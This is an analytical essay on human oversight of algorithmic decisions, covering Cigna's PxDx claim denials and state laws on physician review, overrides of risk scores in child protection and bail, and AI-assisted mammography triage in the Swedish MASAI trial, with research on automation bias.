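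Drozd dismissed all six claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to amend those claims. He let three plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them as plan members, and two of the three also argue that it had broken California law. Cigna objected that federal law on employee benefits overrides the state's rule, but Drozd disagreed because the federal law makes an exception for state regulation of insurance. Other courts don't have to follow his ruling, but its reasoning is useful to any state that wants to decide who may deny a claim.

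By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to both sides' court filing, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The central factual question, what the doctors did before they signed, is still unresolved.

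### State laws on who may deny

California's Health and Safety Code, which the district court quotes, reserves denials based on medical necessity for a licensed physician or another licensed health professional. That person must also be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues". In access control terms, the statute gives the permission to deny to a role and sets conditions for holding that role. The Kisting-Leung plaintiffs are trying to enforce the statute through the state's unfair competition law, which is a slow way to check compliance.

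California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Cristante (2026) writes in *Can AI Replace Doctors?* that the law requires human physicians to affirm medical decisions based on AI.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, describes the review in more detail. It requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The act applies to refusals to pay and to refusals of prior authorisation, the permission some plans require before treatment. It doesn't mention AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is only a list. But it doesn't specify which records the director must read or for how long, and it requires no audits or reporting.

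Seven more states passed laws in 2026. The table combines summaries from Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). A dash means neither source lists such a rule.

| State and start date | Who must decide or review | What the review must involve | How the state or public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, June 2026 | Licensed physician or health professional | Data on the individual patient | Annual reports on denials made with AI |
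| Iowa, July 2026 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | More than the AI's output | Written reasons that name the criteria |
| Alabama, October 2026 | Not AI alone | The patient's history and circumstances | Disclosure of AI use, annual certification |
| Colorado, January 2027 | Qualified professional | The patient's clinical history | Periodic audits of the AI's accuracy |
| Georgia, January 2027 | Licensed health care provider | Clinical judgement, which outranks the AI | – |
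| Utah, January 2027 | Reviewer of the denial | Independent medical judgement | Public approval and denial figures, disclosure of AI use |
| Illinois, January 2028 | A person | Billing information and national coding guidelines | – |

The Illinois law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Maryland's new law requires insurers to report adverse decisions every quarter and lets the state investigate a sharp rise, so it may be useful here even though it is not about AI.

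### Why a denial needs a physician and an approval does not

Arizona's law and most of the others restrict only denials. An insurer can approve a claim by software without anyone looking at it. (Becker's describes the Alabama and Georgia laws in terms that may cover approvals as well.)

Denials require a physician's sign-off and approvals do not, mainly because of who loses from a mistake. An insurer that wrongly pays a claim loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to tighten its rules, but a wrongful denial saves it money and leaves the patient with the loss, often without the patient knowing that anything went wrong. Requiring a physician only for denials puts the check where the insurer's interests conflict with the patient's and keeps straightforward claims out of the doctors' queue.

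Under this arrangement, however, software can approve a useless or even harmful procedure without any physician noticing, and members eventually pay for it through their premiums. Muney made this argument in favor of PxDx. He also said that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

A 2014 Cigna presentation obtained by ProPublica allows a rough estimate of what proper review would have cost. Cigna was then paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system, which can show nerve damage from diabetes. It calculated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. At $200 per full review, the low end of the executives' estimate, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million. Because that is more than the denials would have saved, a law that enforced individual review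 would probably have led Cigna to keep paying for all the tests. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the tests were unnecessary, which the savings figure doesn't show.

In a queue of proposed denials, every case reaches the doctor with the same recommendation. The doctor can agree with one click but has to open a file to disagree, so inattention favours denial. An insurer could reverse this by paying any claim whose file no doctor had opened by a deadline. Unopened files would then cost the insurer money, so it would soon learn how many doctors it needed. None of the laws in the table appears to require this.

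Insurers can also avoid the physician requirement by giving a different reason for the denial. One of the Kisting-Leung plaintiffs received a denial citing a missing or invalid code, and the rules on medical necessity don't clearly apply to that. Downcoding laws in Illinois and Indiana address part of this gap. Since July 2026, Indiana has required a health professional to review a claim before an insurer downcodes it on the basis of AI.

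### Whether naming the right role prevents fast sign-off

Cigna's PxDx system is good evidence that requiring a physician's sign-off doesn't ensure meaningful review. Medical directors signed the denials, and some states already required more than a signature. California required a thorough, fair and objective investigation of claims. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. Yet Cigna had used the system for more than a decade. A former official who helped conceive it said that some colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers approved it.

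Arizona's wording is clearly better than a rule that specifies only the reviewer's role. Signing 50 unread denials with one click is hard to describe as individual review, and a court would probably agree, if Drozd's reading of a much vaguer promise is any guide. But a doctor could click 50 times, at 1.2 seconds a click, and the insurer's records would show 50 separate reviews. Cristante reports a widespread fear that reviewers lack the time, expertise or incentive to set an automated decision aside. The act gives Arizona's regulator no new way to find out whether that fear is justified.

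Doctors who want to read the files may also be under pressure not to. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She kept finding errors in files that the company's nurses had prepared, including wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In one, a nurse had entered the mother as the patient when the request was for her newborn's epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected it, which avoided an almost certain denial. By her account, her managers put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. This is one former employee's story, and it concerns files that doctors did open, not PxDx. Still, it shows that reading a file can catch such errors, and that an employer can discourage careful reading without changing anyone's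 role or permissions. Pressure to keep waiting times short also makes careful reading harder in any busy queue, and Utah's law adds maximum times for decisions.

A minimum reading time would be the simplest remedy but not a very good one, because easy claims don't need it and a doctor can leave a file open without reading. Written reasons are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to Cigna's medical officer, a PxDx denial letter already lists the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy that Cigna applied. Software can fill in all of that, so a requirement to name the criteria would probably not have exposed the system. A reason that mentions something in the patient's own record is harder to produce without reading the record, though that would no longer hold if insurers let AI write those reasons too.

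Records of what the doctors did would be more useful. Cigna tracks the minutes its doctors spend and sends them monthly scorecards of PxDx cases, so a regulator could ask for figures the company already has. It could also ask which files the doctors opened and how often they rejected the software's recommendation. Since a low rejection rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, the regulator would also need outside doctors to recheck a random sample of signed denials against the full patient records. Colorado's audits cover the accuracy of the AI, not the quality of the human review. The same problem arises under European law in deciding whether human involvement in an automated decision is meaningful.

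### What appeals reveal

Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. He then asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Few patients appeal over a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs in Kisting-Leung allege that roughly 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal denied claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. At these rates, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 or 600 appeals. Neither rate measures how many denials were reversed, and van Terheyden's success is one case, so the share of PxDx denials that were wrong remains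 unknown.

Even a complete record of appeals would not show how many denials were wrong. People with strong cases, or with medical training like van Terheyden's, are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed would tend to exaggerate the error rate. The number of successful appeals would understate the harm because, by Cigna's own estimate, 95 per cent of denials go unchallenged. If one in ten of 300,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed 5 per cent of those, a perfect appeals process would correct 1,500 of the 30,000 errors.

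It is also too early to measure the new laws' effects. Arizona's law and the earliest of the 2026 laws took effect only this summer, and several others have yet to start. The figures that Washington, Utah and Maryland will collect may show whether denials rise or fall, but a fall could mean either that doctors are reading the files or that insurers are approving small claims to save doctors' time.

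## Overriding risk scores in child protection and bail

Human review adds nothing when the reviewer approves the software's recommendation without reading the case. A reviewer who reads the case and overrides the recommendation may correct an error or replace a good decision with a bad one. The best evidence on which happens more often comes from child protection hotlines, where officials decide which families to investigate, and bail courts, where they decide whom to release before trial. In both settings, officials see a computed risk score but are free to disregard it.

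### How Allegheny County screens a call

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener records the allegation, identifies the people in the household and looks them up in the county's records. The tool then gives the report a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from the home within two years. Staff use the score, the caller's account and the family's records to decide whether to send an investigator, but the law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

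Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes these rules:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" label | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | A "low-risk protocol" label | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | | The score | None |

Intake supervisors may override either default, and the department says they regularly do. Under the original rule, which covered only high scores, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report if the predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more. Staff followed the default to investigate in 61 per cent of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff were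 clearly not following the default automatically, but the figure doesn't measure whether they dismissed the right reports.

The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence what they conclude about the family.

The tool is still in use, according to the department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. PMC Intelligence Desk, a group that campaigns against such scores, reports in *The Number That Knocks* (2026) that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

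### A fault that showed screeners the wrong scores

In the tool's first years, a technical fault entered zeros for some of the facts about a family, so some screeners saw scores that were too low or too high, though most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared both these and the scores shown with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

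Screeners investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates, so they were not simply following the score on the screen. Where the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the screen marked for mandatory investigation and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake, although they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one.

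This is good evidence that screeners didn't obey the score blindly, but it doesn't show that they noticed anything wrong with it. They could still open the records from which the tool should have calculated the score. A screener who had read about a family's long history would have wanted to investigate the family whatever score she saw. Her decision would then have matched the correct score better than the displayed one, because the correct score reflected the same history. Screeners as a group didn't ignore the tool entirely, since the share of families with the highest correct scores who were investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it.

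The screeners could correct the score because they had a second source of information and the time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and that people trained with a score in front of them might do less well.

### Whether screeners narrowed the racial gap

Screeners' overrides can also change who gets investigated. Cheng, Stapleton and others reported in 2022 that Allegheny's screeners had reduced the racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced. The county then sent them a corrected dataset, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with the corrected data.

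| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The county never let the tool decide alone, so the last row is hypothetical. It assumes an investigation for every child the tool rated high risk, which would have covered 58 per cent of the children, considerably more than the workers investigated. Some of the 17.9-point gap may come from that higher rate, but the hypothetical policy still looks more uneven when measured as a ratio. Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions.

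The gap in the workers' own decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so they reduced disparities only in comparison with using the tool alone, a policy nobody adopted. Other research cited by the county found that the tool helped, with the gap among the highest-risk reports falling from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Both results can be right, because the second compares the workers' decisions before and after they had the tool.

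The correction changed the accuracy results more. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it. After the correction, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. Both this analysis and the study of the fault concern the tool's first version, which the county replaced in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

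### Selective labels

Override decisions are hard to evaluate because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains 20 of them. Every override was right if all 20 would have committed crimes after release, and wrong if none would have. In both cases, the court's records show those 20 people in jail with no new offences.

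If a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and that person is arrested again, the court finds out. It cannot find out whether someone who was detained would have been arrested if released, so a judge's visible mistakes are all releases. A record that counted only those mistakes would favour a judge who detained everybody.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child protection investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the screeners were right to investigate the first group. But investigators can confirm neglect only in homes that someone visits, so the finding doesn't cover families with similar scores whom the screeners dismissed.

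### A trial that used hospital records

Hospitals record injuries whether or not a social worker has visited the family. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used these records to avoid much of the problem in a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, with 4,681 observations. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, much like Allegheny's. They did not have to look at the score, and no score required a particular decision.

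Children in the group with access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Judging by the teams' written notes, the score seems to have shifted their discussions towards factors it didn't include, such as a recent change in the household. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were judging how much a visit would help, which is different from how high the risk is. For example, a family with a long history may score 19 but already have regular contact with a support service, so another visit would achieve little.

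The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. In a version of the paper dated February 2026, Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, or if workers had been required to investigate high scores. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better than under either alternative. These estimates depend on modelling and are less secure than the finding that injuries fell. The results on race are more tentative still, because Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

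Teams may also make limited use of a score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. That is a fair description of these tools, but someone who didn't want to reconsider a decision could say the same thing.

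### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Bail judges appear to do much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judges saw a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. They could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

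The law told these judges to consider only whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, which gives the researchers a clear standard. They still had to separate skill from leniency, because a judge might override the algorithm simply to release more people. So they compared each judge $j$ with the algorithm at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the share of people released by the judge who then missed court or were arrested. $M_{s(j)}$ is what that share would have been if the court had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with those with the lowest scores. If $M_j - M_{s(j)}$ is positive, the judge's overrides increased the share who missed court or were arrested.

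The algorithm's expected results depend partly on people the judge detained, whose behaviour on release nobody could observe. To estimate these results, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within a given shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but release rates ranged from little more than 70 per cent to over 95. The researchers took all defendants below a certain score, plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100 per cent. The height of the line there estimates the share of the whole group, including those in jail, who would have offended or missed court if released. Repeating this at different scores gives the algorithm's expected results at each release rate.

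For all defendants together, the line ends at 14.7 per cent. Among the 83 per cent of defendants whom the judges actually released, the rate was 15.9 per cent. These figures imply a rate of about 9 per cent for the people who stayed in jail:

$$\frac{14.7 - 0.83 \times 15.9}{0.17} \approx 8.8$$

On this estimate, the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they let go. The 9 per cent is very rough, since an error of one point in the 14.7 would shift it by about six points. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges were detaining the most dangerous defendants.

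About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Around 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but the standard error is 14 percentage points, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The main result held when the researchers counted only new arrests, only missed court dates, or the social cost of each offence. The version since published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) reports the same 90/10 split.

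### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. Experience, sex, race and political affiliation didn't distinguish them either. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but the researchers tested several characteristics and this difference was barely statistically significant, so it may be chance.

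The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors in their reports, which did predict misconduct. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race.

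Occasionally, police arrested a defendant for a serious violent crime while that person was on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

Angelova and colleagues could not measure each judge's ability precisely, so their "high-skill" group consists of judges who had a reasonable chance of beating the algorithm, and some of them probably did not. They also formed the groups from the same results they were trying to explain. The differences in behaviour are plausible explanations for now, and a court would want to test them before retraining anyone.

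Recommendations can also influence judges without giving them new information. In the 2023 working paper *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a release goes wrong, the judge presumably faces less blame for following the algorithm's advice than for overriding it.

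### When people and AI do better together

The difference between Larimer County and the bail court fits a wider pattern in laboratory experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. People almost always made the final decision.

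The table gives the average differences in Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in units of the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average difference for the combination |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| With the better of the two, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
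| With the better of the two, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better at the task. In one set of experiments, the AI identified birds correctly 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent and people 55, and together they reached only 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference. Combinations seemed to do better on open-ended work such as writing, but the average gain was small enough to be chance.

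The results varied widely between experiments, and many of the participants were students or online workers with nothing at stake. The AI systems also predated mid-2023. Newer systems probably outperform people at more tasks, and if the pattern holds, human overrides now lower accuracy in more decisions.

The bail judges were in a similar position to the people with the hotel reviews. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report that listed the algorithm's inputs and a few extra facts, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. Larimer's teams had the caller's account and several sets of records, and their members could consult each other. Their aim was also broader than what the score was designed to predict. Whether an override is likely to help seems to depend on whether the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks, and time to use it.

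### Who should hold the power to override

Giving everyone the power to override makes sense at a hotline like Larimer's or Allegheny's. The staff have information the tool lacks, and the fault in Allegheny shows why someone must be able to disregard a score. It makes less sense where the reviewer sees little beyond the algorithm's inputs. A court in that position could at least require judges to name the fact outside the algorithm that justifies an override. Judges could still name a useless fact, such as a missing telephone number, but the court could learn which reasons lead to good overrides.

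Reserving overrides for supervisors is harder to assess because none of these studies compares supervisors' overrides with their staff's. Involving a second person does seem worthwhile when a mistaken override is likely to stay hidden. In child protection, this applies to dismissing a high-risk report, and Allegheny already involves a supervisor in those decisions. In bail, it applies to detaining someone the algorithm would release, and the second person would have to be another judge. At the rates in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a second judge would be needed in about three cases a day.

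The third possibility is to give override power only to people whose record shows that they use it well. Records do carry information. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64. But a single judge's record is a poor basis for a decision about that judge. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released around 507 people. With a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, the margin of error is

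$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{507}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

which is larger than the 2.4 points by which the average judge fell short. Reducing the margin to 2.4 points would take about six years of cases, even ignoring the uncertainty about the algorithm's own results. A court that restricted the judges with the worst records would probably make better decisions overall, and would also restrict some judges who were merely unlucky.

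Scoring individual judges could also threaten their independence. Judges are supposed to decide cases without fearing that an unpopular decision will hurt their careers, and a published score would add to that fear. There is some evidence for this concern. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure had made the judges harsher but not more accurate. A crude score that counted only visible failures would also push judges to be harsher.

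Taking the power to override away from particular judges goes further, because whoever sets the algorithm's threshold would then decide their cases. The objection based on judicial independence seems strong enough to rule that out, given how uncertain the records of individual judges are. It is much weaker against feedback that only the judge sees and that compares the judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Call screeners don't have a judge's independence to protect, and their managers already supervise their work. Allegheny County plans to give its screeners tailored feedback on when their overrides help or do harm. A county that does this for several years, and links its decisions to hospital records as in Larimer, would have a reasonable basis for deciding which screeners should need a second opinion.

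## Reading mammograms with AI triage

Some of the best evidence that a review queue sorted by AI can work comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with AI support, however, examine the same images as the software, so they have much less of an advantage over it than Larimer County's social workers, who knew things about a family that the risk score left out. Pooled experiments on people working with AI also give little reason to expect the combination to outperform the better of the two.

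### Two readers and a consensus meeting

In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists independently read each screening mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Some cases then go to a consensus meeting, which *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes as two radiologists taking a second look at difficult findings and jointly deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. A clear result therefore normally requires dual approval, and the consensus meeting is the escalation step.

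The second reading finds few additional cancers for the time it takes. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,270 extra readings. At the 50 readings an hour they assume, each additional cancer takes about 45 hours of a radiologist's time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

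### How the Swedish trial changed the queue

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned her images to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. Of 106,106 women, 172 opted out. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

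In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or higher. The top 1 per cent or so were labelled "extra high risk", and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Any radiologist could refer a case to a consensus meeting.

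The AI determined how many people looked at each image but could not recall or clear anyone. This is a simpler job than in learning to defer, where the system decides some cases itself. The table shows how the queue was divided for the first 80,000 women in the trial, half of whom were in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Women | Readers | Recalled | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
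| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 259 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 416 | 208 | 14 |

(The software failed to score another 306 examinations, which got ordinary double reading.)

The second reader's time went to 7 per cent of the women, who had 85 per cent of the cancers that the screening found. Radiologists spent about 100 hours reading low-scoring images for every cancer found among them. Letting the software clear all images scoring 1 to 7 would have saved roughly 600 hours and spared up to 253 women an unnecessary recall, though some of them had reported symptoms and might have needed tests anyway. It would also have missed at least six cancers. Lång and colleagues kept a person on every case partly because the law and ethics of letting AI read alone are unsettled.

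### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

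| | Reading with AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent). They recalled 83 more women in that group, including 76 more with cancer. They also did 44 per cent fewer readings, which saved about 970 hours at 50 readings an hour. Consensus meetings handled 3.8 per cent of examinations in the AI group and 3.7 per cent in the other, so the work hadn't simply moved there.

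Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome. The researchers had decided in advance to accept reading with AI if it led to at most 20 per cent more of them. They observed 12 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Reading with AI met the criterion because the upper limit was just under 20 per cent. The interval also included a possible increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

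This follow-up avoids much of the selective labels problem that arises in bail and child protection. A cancer that a radiologist misses will often grow until the woman or her doctor notices it, and it enters the cancer registry whether or not anyone recalled her. Slow-growing cancers can still stay hidden for more than two years.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. But screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction in interval cancers would be only about 33, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Some will have been dangerous cancers found early. Others may be overdiagnoses, cancers that would never have harmed the woman but are treated anyway.

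The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is

$$\frac{338}{338 + 82} \approx 80.5\%$$

and an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as a dangerous one. The types of cancer are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra, 53 were invasive, and the two groups had equal numbers of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show whether the AI group goes on to have fewer advanced cancers. As Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

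### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

A much smaller experiment shows that the same kind of work can go badly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment.

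| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which presumably helped the radiologists, rather than with no suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

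*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without AI. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to automation bias, especially given what Dratsch and colleagues found.

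Teaching people about AI may not solve the problem either. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

### Why the trial went better than the experiment

Much of the difference could come from how often the AI was wrong. If a reader is correct in a share $a$ of cases when the suggestion is right and $b$ when it is wrong, and a share $q$ of suggestions is wrong, overall accuracy is

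$$(1 - q)\,a + q\,b$$

The inexperienced radiologists scored about 62 per cent overall when 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If only 2 per cent had been wrong and they had behaved the same way, they would have scored 78.5 per cent. A programme with a good AI system can therefore get good results even if its radiologists are just as easily misled. MASAI measured the results of the whole arrangement, which don't show that its radiologists would have resisted a wrong suggestion.

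The radiologists in MASAI also had more reason to doubt the software than Dratsch and colleagues' participants, who learned to trust their system because its first ten suggestions were all correct. In MASAI, about 13 of every 14 images with the highest score led to no cancer diagnosis at screening. Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women with the "extra high risk" label. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled 189 of the 490 with this label, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling every woman with the label would have added up to 301 recalls. Some of the dismissals may have been wrong, since Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 45 per cent of interval cancers had a score of 10 at the previous screening.

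Lång and colleagues wanted radiologists to know the AI's risk score, so that they would be readier to clear a low-risk image and slower to dismiss a high-risk one. They concluded that this had not introduced harmful automation bias, because false positives hadn't risen. But that only tests whether radiologists followed the AI when it wrongly gave a high score. A low score for a cancer is more dangerous, because a single radiologist then reads the image expecting to find nothing. Sánchez cites a study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. The interval cancers are better evidence about this danger, and they suggest that any such misses did not outweigh the cancers the AI helped to catch.

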